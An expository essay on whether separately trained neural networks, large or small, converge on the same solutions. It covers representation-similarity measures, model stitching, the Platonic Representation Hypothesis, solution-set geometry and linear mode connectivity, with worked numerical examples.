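# Do larger neural networks converge on the same solutions, and are they the ones small task-specific networks find?

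## What it means for two networks to reach the same solution

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A series of layers turns an input, such as an image or a sentence encoded as a list of numbers, into a prediction. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training starts with random weights. It computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

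Because training starts from random weights, two runs on the same data rarely end with the same weights. It is harder to tell whether they reach the same *solution*. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) names two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network has its own internals, incompatible with the rest. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks have roughly the same internals. A common claim in machine learning is that small networks trained on narrow tasks fit the first scenario and larger networks fit the second.

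A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The width of a layer is its number of units. Capacity is the range of functions a network can express, and engineers raise it by adding width, layers or weights. "Convergence" here means that separately trained networks become more similar as some factor, such as size, increases. Elsewhere in the field, it can also mean that a single training run settles down.

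### Four levels of sameness

Two trained networks can match in their weights, the function they compute, their internal representations, or the algorithm they carry out. Even very small networks can match in one of these ways and differ in another.

Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit applies the ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose training ends with

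f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x).

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases, with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 2 and 3. Swapping the hidden units, along with their weights, changes the input weights to −1 and 1 and the output weights to 3 and 2. Both networks still give the same output for every input, such as 8 for x = 4 and 3 for x = −1, because the order in which the hidden units' contributions are added doesn't matter. But averaging the two sets of weights makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. The distance between raw weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks behave differently, and wider layers allow far more reorderings.

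A network's *function* is its full mapping from inputs to outputs. Two networks with the same function are interchangeable to a user who sees only their inputs and outputs.

The *representation* is the vector that a layer assigns to each input. For x = 4, the original network's hidden layer holds (4, 0) and the swapped network's holds (0, 4). Most people would call these the same representation, so a definition of "same" has to specify which changes do not count. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the measures in use, lists six groups of such changes: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the vectors, scaling them all by one factor, applying any invertible linear map, shifting them by a constant, and combining the linear maps with shifts. The choice of group matters because two representations that differ only by a change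 in that group get the same score as two identical ones.

The *algorithm* is the sequence of steps that leads from input to output. Two programs can use very different algorithms and still produce identical outputs. For example, one can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. This is the hardest level to check in networks because it has no standard similarity score, and researchers usually have to work out what a network's units compute.

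Two networks that match at one level may not match at others. If they have the same architecture and identical weights, their representations and outputs are also the same. Klabunde and colleagues point out that different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. Their outputs may also agree only because the test inputs are easy, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

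### Comparing outputs

Accuracy is a crude way to compare two functions because it can hide large differences between them. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs may be wrong on the same inputs, or on entirely separate ones, in which case they disagree on 20% of all inputs. Counting disagreements is better, but the count does not reflect how confident each answer is.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the probabilities. If one network assigns probabilities p to the possible answers and another assigns q, the divergence is

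KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) · log( p(c) / q(c) ),

where the sum runs over all answers c. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both answer "cat", so a count of disagreements records nothing. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.9·log(1.5) + 0.1·log(0.25), or about 0.23. In the opposite direction it is about 0.31. Researchers who want one number regardless of direction often compare each distribution with the average of the two and take the mean, which gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Either way the score concerns only the outputs, on the inputs someone chose to test. Two networks with different internal algorithms can have a divergence of exactly zero.

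### Comparing representations

Representations are harder to compare, because the third unit in one network has no particular relation to the third unit in another, and the layers may differ in width. One way around this is to compare the relations among inputs in each network, as centered kernel alignment (CKA) does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for neural networks.

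The procedure is short. Feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the hidden vectors as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. Subtract each column's average. Then XXᵀ is an n-by-n table that holds, for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their vectors in one network, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other. Multiply the tables entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the sizes of both tables:

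CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖ ).

The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the units, rotating the vectors or scaling them all by the same factor does not change it. A general linear map, which stretches some directions more than others, does. Kornblith and colleagues chose a score that is sensitive to such maps, even though multiplying the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by A⁻¹ leaves the network's output the same. They did so partly because training is sensitive to the scale of different directions. They also prove that a score unchanged by all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once the layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs.

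CKA can also mislead, partly because it does not measure whether the network uses a feature. In a thought experiment by Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, even though the original features are unchanged. Conversely, scrambling the pixels of an internal image map destroys its spatial structure but does not change CKA, because scrambling is a kind of rotation.

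Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, is more local. For each input, it takes the k nearest neighbours in each network's representation and computes the fraction that the two sets share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses mKNN as its main measure when it argues that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike.

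An example with five images is small enough to calculate in full. Suppose two networks each represent every image as a single number, and let k = 2.

| Image | Position in network 1 | Position in network 2 | Two nearest in network 1 | Two nearest in network 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2/2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2/2 |
| horse | 3 | 7 | dog, cat | car, dog | 1/2 |
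| car | 7 | 8 | horse, lorry | horse, dog | 1/2 |
| lorry | 12 | 15 | car, horse | car, horse | 2/2 |

The average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because unrelated representations of five points would already average k/(n − 1) = 0.5. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

If the lorry in network 2 moves from 15 to 1,500, no neighbour set changes and mKNN stays at 0.8, but CKA on the same points drops from about 0.94 to 0.71. This is because mKNN ignores the order of the neighbours, their distances, and everything about pairs that lie far apart. Huh and colleagues defend this on the ground that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Someone who thinks the overall layout of a representation is part of the solution will prefer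 CKA. The claim that "representations converge" can therefore be true on one measure and false on the other, even when both are calculated correctly.

### Joining two networks together

Model stitching attaches the first layers of network B to the last layers of network A and tests whether the hybrid still works, instead of comparing the networks' vectors. Without an adapter, this fails even in trivial cases. In the two-unit example, feeding the original network's hidden vector (4, 0) into the swapped network's output weights 3 and 2 gives 12, but the right answer is 8. The experimenter therefore freezes both networks and trains one simple layer between them, usually a linear map. In this example, a map that swaps the two coordinates corrects the output.

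Building on Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the lowest loss the hybrid can reach with any permitted adapter, minus network A's own loss. A penalty near zero means that B's early layers supply what A's later layers need. The penalty is also easier to interpret than CKA, because a rise of 3 percentage points in error has a clear meaning, while it is hard to say what the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 means.

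The adapter has to stay simple, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. A standard control is to stitch from an untrained network with random weights, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes as a measure of unwanted learning. Even a linear adapter can give misleading results. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), an adapter trained only to get the final outputs right can overstate similarity, since it may exploit quirks in how the receiving network makes decisions. An adapter trained to reproduce the hidden vectors directly can understate similarity, since it is also penalized for mismatches that don't affect the later layers.

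Stitching with the task loss does not measure anything the later layers do not use. The 1,000 noise coordinates do not affect the result, because the adapter can drop them. Unlike CKA and mKNN, stitching can also give different results depending on which network supplies the early layers. B's early layers may work well in A even if A's early layers are useless in B.

### Small with small, large with large, large with small

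The claim about small and large networks involves comparing small networks with each other, large networks with each other, and large networks with small ones. Knowing whether the networks match in two of these comparisons does not determine whether they match in the third.

Suppose the target is a curve with two equal bumps, one on the left and one on the right, and a small network has only enough units to produce one bump. Depending on the random seed, a small network learns either the left bump or the right one, with the same loss. A larger network can produce both, and if training finds that solution, every seed gives the same curve. Large networks then agree with each other even though small ones don't, and no small network matches a large one because it can't produce both bumps.

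If the right bump in the example is made taller, the best single bump is always the one on the right. Small networks now agree with each other, and so do large ones, but the two groups still differ. If the left bump is removed, small and large networks can all draw the same curve. Large networks could become more similar to each other in each of these cases, so their rising similarity alone can't show that they have found the same solution as the small ones. Huh and colleagues, who expect larger models to converge, still consider it reasonable that a network with a million weights and one with a billion might detect a dog using quite different representations.

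"The same solution" is also harder to define when one network is larger than the other. The two-bump network contains everything the left-bump network does. If its hidden layer is stitched under the small network's output, a linear adapter can discard the extra features without hurting performance. If the small network's hidden layer is stitched under the large network's output, the right bump is missing. CKA gives the same score in both directions, and that score would fall below 1 because the large network's extra features enter the calculation. Whether this counts as "the same solution plus something" or "a different solution" depends partly on what one wants to know. Finding the small solution inside a large model may be enough for someone who hopes to understand the large model by studying the small one, but not for someone who wants to predict all of the large model's behaviour.

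All these scores also need inputs that both networks can process, or at least matched pairs such as an image and its caption. A network that only adds numbers modulo a prime, wrapping around as hours do on a clock, accepts only those numbers as input, so comparing it with a large language model can cover only how the language model does modular addition.

### Size is not breadth

The common claim also conflates network size with breadth of training. Small networks in research papers are usually trained for a single, narrow goal, while large released models are usually trained on vast and varied data. If the large models turn out more alike, the cause might be their size, the breadth of their training, or a combination of the two. Huh and colleagues attribute convergence to "scaling model size, as well as data and task diversity", but they then state separate hypotheses for capacity and for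 the number of tasks.

Separating the effects of size and breadth takes four kinds of network: small and narrow, small and broad, large and narrow, and large and broad. Comparing an arithmetic network with a commercial language model covers only the first and last of these. To isolate size, an experimenter has to vary the width or the number of layers while holding the data and tasks fixed. To isolate breadth, the experimenter has to keep the network the same and add data or tasks. Breadth is not quite a single factor, since a million more examples of the same task and a thousand new tasks might have different effects.

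The two-bump curve shows why larger networks and broader training data could have opposite effects on agreement. Suppose two large networks are trained only on data from the left half of the line. Both have the capacity to draw the right bump, but they have no training examples there, so their outputs on the right depend on their random starts and the tendencies of the training procedure. Extra capacity without extra data can therefore allow the networks to differ more. Data from the whole line prevents this, provided the networks are large enough to fit it.

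## The argument that larger networks converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger and more broadly trained networks to end up with similar representations. The reasons rest on a simple picture of training. From the set F of functions that a network can express, training looks for a function f that makes

(average loss of f on the training data) + R(f)

as small as possible. R(f) is a penalty on complicated functions. Engineers sometimes add one explicitly, and the training procedure may also favour simple functions by itself. A larger network enlarges F, more data and tasks add terms to the loss, and a preference for simplicity acts through R. Huh and colleagues argue that each of these pushes networks towards the same representation.

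The conclusion builds on the "Anna Karenina" scenario of Bansal and colleagues, which leads them to two predictions. The first, "all roads lead to Rome", is that the early layers of one successful network should work inside another, whatever the starting weights, architecture or task. The second, "more is better", is that a network with more data, width or training time should have better versions of the same internals, so its early layers should improve a weaker network. Bansal and colleagues found support for both when they stitched image classifiers together. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish two readings of this claim. The modest reading is that networks come to share a statistical model of their observations, and the strong reading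 is that they recover the structure of reality. They argue that similarity scores can't establish the strong reading. The modest reading is enough to answer whether networks reach the same solution.

Huh and colleagues also measured released models and found more similarity among the more capable ones. Gröger and colleagues later found that much of the trend with size depends on the similarity measure, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts. Readers can check the argument itself without any measurements.

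### A larger network may be able to express the optimum

According to the capacity hypothesis, larger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge on a shared representation. Huh and colleagues suppose that one representation is globally optimal for the usual training objectives. A small network may be unable to express it. In that case, training finds the best function the network can express, which may differ between small networks with different architectures. A large network is more likely to be able to express the optimum or something close to it. With enough data and a good enough training procedure, large networks should therefore all learn nearly the same representation.

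A småll example with three training points illustrates this. The input is a single number x, and the correct outputs are 0 at x = −1, 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. One small network can express only functions of the form a·x, and another only b·x². If the loss is the average squared error, the best fits are a = 1 and b = 1, each with a loss of 2/3. These two networks disagree at x = −1, where the first outputs −1 and the second outputs 1. A larger network that can express every a·x + b·x² reaches zero loss only at a = b = 1, so all such networks that fit the data perfectly compute x + x².

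The small networks disagree here because they can express different functions. Two networks of the a·x kind would agree perfectly, even in their mistakes, because a = 1 is the only best choice for both. So the capacity argument gives no reason to expect two small networks with the same architecture but different seeds to disagree. They would disagree only if some of the compromises available to them were tied for best, as with the single bump that could go on the left or on the right.

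Small networks that can't express the optimum don't find the large networks' solution, as in the two-bump example. If a small network can express the optimum, as may happen on an easy task, it can already agree with large networks, and extra size adds nothing. The "more is better" picture differs in that the weaker network already has a rougher version of the stronger network's internals.

### More tasks leave fewer solutions

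The multitask scaling hypothesis is that the more tasks a network must handle, the fewer representations can handle them all. Huh and colleagues treat each training example and each objective as a constraint, and they expect fewer representations to satisfy all the constraints as more are added. They count next-word prediction on varied text as many tasks at once, which would make language models among the most constrained networks.

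They trace the idea to the *contravariance principle* of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who wanted to explain why artificial networks trained on hard tasks often resemble brains. A difficult goal has fewer solutions than an easy one, so any two systems that reach it are more likely to be alike. In Cao and Yamins's example, far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs into a thousand categories.

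They define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A can also solve B. They acknowledge that this definition makes the principle a tautology. How often real tasks are related in this way is an open question. Even their own example fits the definition only loosely, since a network with a thousand object labels can't classify shapes as circles or squares without some further training.

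The set of solutions also doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to the number of tasks, contrary to what Huh and colleagues suggest. In the example with three inputs, adding a second copy of the point at x = 1 rules out no solutions. Neither does adding a new task that the existing solutions already handle.

Even if a network has fewer solutions available, those solutions aren't necessarily more similar to each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a work on the control of movement, raises this objection to the contravariance principle, noting that a few very different solutions can vary more than many nearly identical ones. Eliminating solutions can't increase the largest difference between them, but it can increase the typical difference. Suppose a task has ten solutions, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Two solutions drawn at random without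 replacement differ greatly 20% of the time. If a second task eliminates eight of the nine, only two solutions are left, and any two networks that have found different solutions now differ greatly.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) addresses part of this problem by stating the principle precisely for networks of a fixed size. Its measure of difficulty, m, is the smallest number of units in a layer that any good enough solution has to use. A unit counts as used if its nonlinearity affects the next layer on the task's inputs. Suppose the layer has d units, and a linear map plus a shift turns the first network's representation into the second's, both at this layer and at the next. Then at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units each match a single unit in the second, up to a change of scale.

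The guaranteed share of matching units shrinks when a layer gets wider but the task stays the same. If a task requires 80 units in a layer of 100, the theorem guarantees a match for 80% of the layer's units. If the layer is widened to 1,000 and the task still requires only 80, the guarantee falls to 8%. The other units may still match, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Harder tasks raise m and so increase the guaranteed share.

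A second theorem by Yamins and Nayebi drops the assumption that the layers already correspond. If two networks match linearly at the final layer, their earlier layers also match linearly, except for a vanishing share of weight settings. The theorem requires minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units. Cao and Yamins had likewise suggested shrinking a network to constrain it, and thought their approach would work best with networks just large enough for the task. Their advice to keep networks small is in tension with the capacity hypothesis.

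Yamins and Nayebi answer that a network can have many more weights than it needs without having many idle units. They point out that language models keep improving as developers add capacity along with data and computing power, which suggests that the extra units are useful. They present this as a plausible guess and propose testing it by pruning units or retraining narrower networks. They acknowledge that training might favour the exceptional settings, but see no reason to expect this.

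Their claim is also narrower than that of Huh and colleagues in that it concerns two solutions to the same task, whereas the Platonic hypothesis extends to networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. And the solutions may be more alike at only one level. Yamins and Nayebi cite experiments by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Harder tasks made networks trained from different random seeds more similar in their internal dynamics but less similar in their weights.

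### Size adds solutions unless something else removes them

Let ε be the highest loss at which a function still counts as a solution, and let S be the set of functions in F whose loss is at most ε on every task. Two facts follow from this definition alone.

- Keep F and ε fixed, and add a task. Any function that passes the longer list of tests also passes the shorter one, so S shrinks or stays the same.
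- Keep the tasks and ε fixed, and enlarge F. Every earlier solution is still available and still passes, so S grows or stays the same.

Broader training therefore narrows the set of solutions, while a larger network widens it. Huh and colleagues accept the point about size when they introduce their third hypothesis, where they say that larger models cover more of the possible ways to fit the same data.

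The three-point example shows how this can undo the convergence. If the network grows again, it can express a·x + b·x² + c·x³. At the training inputs −1, 0 and 1, x³ equals x, so x³ + x² fits the data as well as x + x², as does any mixture with b = 1 and a + c = 1. These functions give different outputs only on inputs outside the training data, such as x = 2.

| Function | At x = −1 | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | Training loss |
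|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| x² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2/3 |
| x + x² | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| x³ + x² | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| ½x + ½x³ + x² | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |

The function a run learns depends on where it starts. Because x and x³ are equal at every training point, ordinary gradient descent changes a and c by the same amount at each step. A run that starts at a = 0.4 and c = 0 ends at a = 0.7 and c = 0.3, and outputs 7.8 at x = 2. A run that starts at a = 0 and c = 0.4 outputs 10.2. The largest networks therefore differ from one another in this example, while the medium-sized networks all output 6.

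Size therefore produces convergence only if the optimum is unique, the threshold tightens as networks grow, or training selects among the functions that fit.

**A unique optimum.** Adding one more training example, with the answer 6 at x = 2, forces c = 0 and makes x + x² the only perfect fit again. The large networks now converge on the same function because of the new example, not because of their size. Huh and colleagues make their capacity argument conditional on sufficient data, but how much is sufficient depends on the size of the network. Three examples were enough for the medium-sized network and too few for the largest. If the comparison is between representations, the optimal representation must also be unique, which a unique function doesn't guarantee.

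**A tighter threshold.** People usually compare trained networks at the best loss each size can reach, and large networks can often reach a lower one. In the example, if a loss of 2/3 counts as good enough, each small network has exactly one solution. The medium-sized network's solutions form a disc containing every pair (a, b) within a distance of 1 from (1, 1), and both small solutions lie on its edge. If the threshold falls to 0.01, the small networks have no solutions and the disc's radius shrinks to about 0.12. At a threshold of zero, the medium-sized network's only solution is (1, 1).

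So a larger network can have a smaller set of solutions if the loss threshold falls as the network grows. But this kind of training loss can't go below zero. Once networks fit their training data perfectly, the threshold can't fall any further, and more growth can only add solutions. In the example's largest network, even a threshold of zero leaves a line of solutions instead of a point. Large language models may be further from this limit, because their loss on unseen text has kept falling as developers add capacity and data together.

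Huh and colleagues' simplicity bias hypothesis is that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and that bigger networks do so more strongly. The causes they suggest include explicit penalties, such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and tendencies that networks show without any such penalty. A strong enough preference can outweigh the growth in the number of possible fits.

A preference for simplicity makes large networks converge only if it picks out one solution. In the example, a slight preference for small squared weights leads all the largest networks to ½x + ½x³ + x², so they output 9 at x = 2. A preference for low powers of x makes them all output 6, while a preference for as few terms as possible leaves 6 and 12 tied. Large networks can therefore agree with each other but disagree with the medium-sized ones, depending on which kind of simplicity training favors.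 The set argument also can't show that bigger networks have a stronger bias toward simplicity, which is an empirical claim.

Selection can still be powerful, at least in a simplified kind of network. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. Each layer can undo an invertible change to the one before, so infinitely many weight settings give the same outputs. For almost all of these settings, the network's representations don't match those of another given network, even after rotation and scaling.

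Ziyin and Chuang add a small penalty on the squared size of the gradient. This penalty approximates the effect of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time. They prove that among the weight settings with the lowest loss, those with the smallest penalty all have the same representation up to rotation and scaling. This holds for every pair of layers, even when two networks differ in width and depth and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

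The theorem requires only that the networks be wide enough to express the target, and any further width doesn't affect whether they converge. The proof describes the minima of the penalized loss, not the training process. It also assumes that the remaining errors are independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang list several ways the result can fail.

*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) presents the same result as evidence for a mechanism outside all three hypotheses, on the grounds that all the candidate solutions compute the same function, so none is simpler than another. That is true of the functions, but the penalty is still lower for some weights than for others, which could reasonably be called a simplicity bias at the level of weights. Under either description, the agreement comes from the training procedure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From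 Plato to Aristotle*, reach a related conclusion for separately trained models: the procedure and the objective determine which standards of similarity the models meet reliably from run to run.

### Special-purpose networks

Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. A network built for a single purpose may do well with a shortcut, or with a representation that is effective but detached from reality, and either may be more efficient than a general solution. In the three-point example, x³ is a shortcut because it matches x across the narrow range of training inputs.

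They also suggest that similarity has a limit when networks receive different information or have too little capacity. This limit would depend on how much information the inputs share and on what each network can express. A small network could then agree only partly with a large one, however long training continues.

Even with this exception, networks trained on the *same* narrow task could converge, because the training procedure may favour one shortcut that networks reach from every seed. A large general network could also use the same method as a small specialist on the specialist's task. The argument doesn't establish whether either happens, and these two cases matter most for a network trained only to add numbers modulo a prime.

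## How the set of solutions changes as a network grows

When a network fits its training data perfectly, it is easy to calculate how much adding weights enlarges its set of solutions. It is harder to tell whether the new solutions matter, because many weight settings compute the same function and training reaches only some of those that compute different functions.

### Counting the free directions

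Suppose a network has n weights and m training examples, each with a single number as its correct answer. To fit the data perfectly, the weights must satisfy m equations in n unknowns. If the equations were linear and independent, the solutions would form a flat set of dimension n − m, just as one equation in three unknowns defines a plane. A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, but *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that the zero-loss set, which contains every weight setting that fits the training data perfectly, is generically a smooth surface that also has dimension n − m.

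"Generically" means that the result may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the training answers. The theorem also requires more weights than examples and a smooth nonlinear function in each unit, which rules out ReLU because it has a corner at zero. If each answer has several numbers, each number counts as an equation.

A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer and one output has 12 parameters for each hidden unit (ten input weights, a constant and an output weight), plus a constant for the output unit. Each training example sets one equation that the parameters must satisfy, so with 200 hidden units and 100 examples, the zero-loss set has 2,401 − 100 = 2,301 dimensions. With 400 hidden units, it has 4,801 − 100 = 4,701. Doubling the width adds 2,400 parameters but no equations, so the zero-loss set gains 2,400 dimensions.

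The zero-loss set can also be empty. Cooper shows that it is generically nonempty if the last hidden layer has more units than there are training examples and the units use a smoothed version of ReLU. In a later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects much narrower networks to have solutions too. According to *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024), a published version of the theorem also covers sufficiently wide networks with other common nonlinear functions, such as tanh. None of this applies directly to large language models, which usually train on more words than they have weights and can't predict text perfectly.

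### A regression with two weights

The dimension of the zero-loss set doesn't measure how much the solutions differ. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) describes a model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and whose only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. The model fits this example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. With two weights and one equation, the solutions form a line.

With squared error, the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². As with x and x³ in the previous section, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant.

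| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for 1 + 1 | Output for 1 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

All three runs end with zero loss, but only the run from (0, 0) has learned to add.

A run that starts at (a, b) outputs 1 + (a − b)/2 when given 1 + 0. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, this output has a standard deviation of about 0.71 across seeds. If the weights' standard deviation is 0.01, the output's is only about 0.007. Small initial weights therefore lead different runs to nearly the same solution, even though the line of solutions is unchanged.

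With weight decay, training reaches the same solution from any starting point. Weight decay adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which then has a single minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 2/(2 + λ). For λ = 0.01, both weights end at about 0.995. In Musat's runs, which started at (−1, 1), the weights first moved to about (0, 2) and nearly fitted the training example within ten steps. Weight decay then took a few hundred steps to move them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1). A smaller λ keeps the weights closer to this line but makes the second phase longer. If training stops as soon as the model fits its data, different seeds still give different solutions.

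Musat proves a similar result for smooth networks in general, in the limit of extremely small steps and weight decay. Once training reaches the zero-loss set, the weights stay close to it and move along it in the direction that reduces the sum of their squares fastest.

Weight decay needn't lead every run to the same point, because a curved set of solutions can have several points with the smallest weight norm. Suppose the model f(x) = w₂·w₁·x is trained on one example, with input 1 and answer 1. The zero-loss set is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which has two branches. Very weak decay takes a run on one branch to (1, 1) and a run on the other to (−1, −1). In this example, both runs still learn the same function, since every point on the curve gives f(x) = x.

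### Weight settings that compute the same function

Moving along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the function, unlike moving along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. The curve exists because of a symmetry, which is a change of weights that leaves the function the same. Here, the symmetry multiplies one weight by some number and divides the other by it. Reordering hidden units is also a symmetry, and it greatly increases the number of solutions. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reports that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent orderings, and that ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109. Weight decay doesn't favor any of these orderings, because reordering the weights doesn't change their total size.

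Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, showed how these equivalent solutions become connected as a network gets wider. They start from a minimal network, which reaches zero loss but couldn't do so with one unit fewer, and assume its solution is unique apart from reordering of its units. If the network has one hidden layer of r units, its solutions are r! isolated points in weight space. Adding one unit joins them all into one connected set. In deeper networks, adding one unit to every hidden layer does the same.

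The two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), shows how an extra unit connects separate solutions. If a third unit is added with an output weight of zero, its input weight can change to 1 without affecting the output, which makes it a duplicate of the first unit. The output weight of 2 can then move gradually from the first unit to the third, with the two weights always adding up to 2. The first unit now has an output weight of zero, so it can take over from the second in the same way, and the second can then take over from the third. This swaps the original two units without changing the function at any point. Şimşek and colleagues leave ReLU out of their general count because rescaling its weights creates further solutions, but the path described here still exists. In their count, going from two units to three turns two isolated points into 12 connected flat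 pieces, and going from three to four turns six points into 60.

They also prove that, with unlimited data covering every possible input and hidden units that use certain smooth nonlinear functions, every zero-loss setting of a wider network computes the same function as the minimal network. Each hidden unit in the wider network either copies a unit of the minimal network or belongs to a group whose contributions cancel out. To test this, they generated data from a network with four hidden units and trained 50 networks with ten hidden units on it. All 50 reached essentially zero loss, and all 500 of their hidden units were copies or cancelling units. Removing the redundant units would recover the small network.

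This is the clearest case in which large and small networks share a solution, but it holds only under strict conditions. With limited data, other functions may fit the data equally well but differ on new inputs, like x³ + x² in the previous section. The theorem also doesn't cover some standard nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, which have additional symmetries.

The same work suggests that two small networks with the same architecture might also end up different because one gets stuck during training, even if both could express the optimum. When the data came from a network with four hidden units, networks with five found a perfect fit from only a fraction of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 did so consistently. Şimşek and colleagues link the failures to saddle points, where the slope is zero although the loss could still fall. Networks barely larger than the minimum have far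 more families of saddle points than families of solutions, while in very wide networks the families of solutions outnumber those of saddle points.

### Straight lines between trained networks

If two trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, reordering the neurons would make their weights match. Researchers test a weaker version of this idea by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*.

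There is a large barrier between the two-unit network and its swapped copy, because averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero. If the correct outputs are 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = −1, the barrier in mean squared error is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. Swapping one network's units back removes the barrier.

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the units of most networks trained by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the line between the networks. Ainsworth and colleagues developed fast methods for finding such reorderings, for example by pairing units that have similar weights or respond similarly to the same inputs. They then trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and varied their width.

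On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, networks of the standard width still had a barrier after reordering. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for large ResNets. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and is much harder, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%. The researchers suspect wider networks would have a smaller barrier there too, but they didn't test this.

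Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, saw the same pattern in fully connected networks. Reordering the neurons removed the barrier in wide enough networks, but they found no reordering that did so in narrower ones. They take this to suggest that narrow networks find different solutions, but acknowledge that a better reordering may exist. There are far too many orderings to check them all. Ainsworth and colleagues also raise the possibility that narrow networks differ by some symmetry other than reordering. These results are therefore stronger evidence that wide networks find similar solutions than that narrow networks find different ones.

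Width alone doesn't put every solution in the same region; the connection also depends on training. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering of neurons can connect, although ordinary training doesn't seem to produce them. They also couldn't find connections between networks early in training.

Even among trained networks, a connection between two of them may not extend to a larger group. Network B might need one reordering to connect to network A and a different one to connect to network C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the claim that each pair can be connected after reordering from the stronger claim that a single reordering of each network connects it to all the others. It conjectures that the stronger claim holds for sufficiently wide networks.

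Two networks can have no barrier between them and still be different. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) explains that if reordering makes two sets of weights nearly equal, the networks between them should have nearly the same outputs. But *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a finding that very wide networks tend to connect without any reordering, because the merged network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged.

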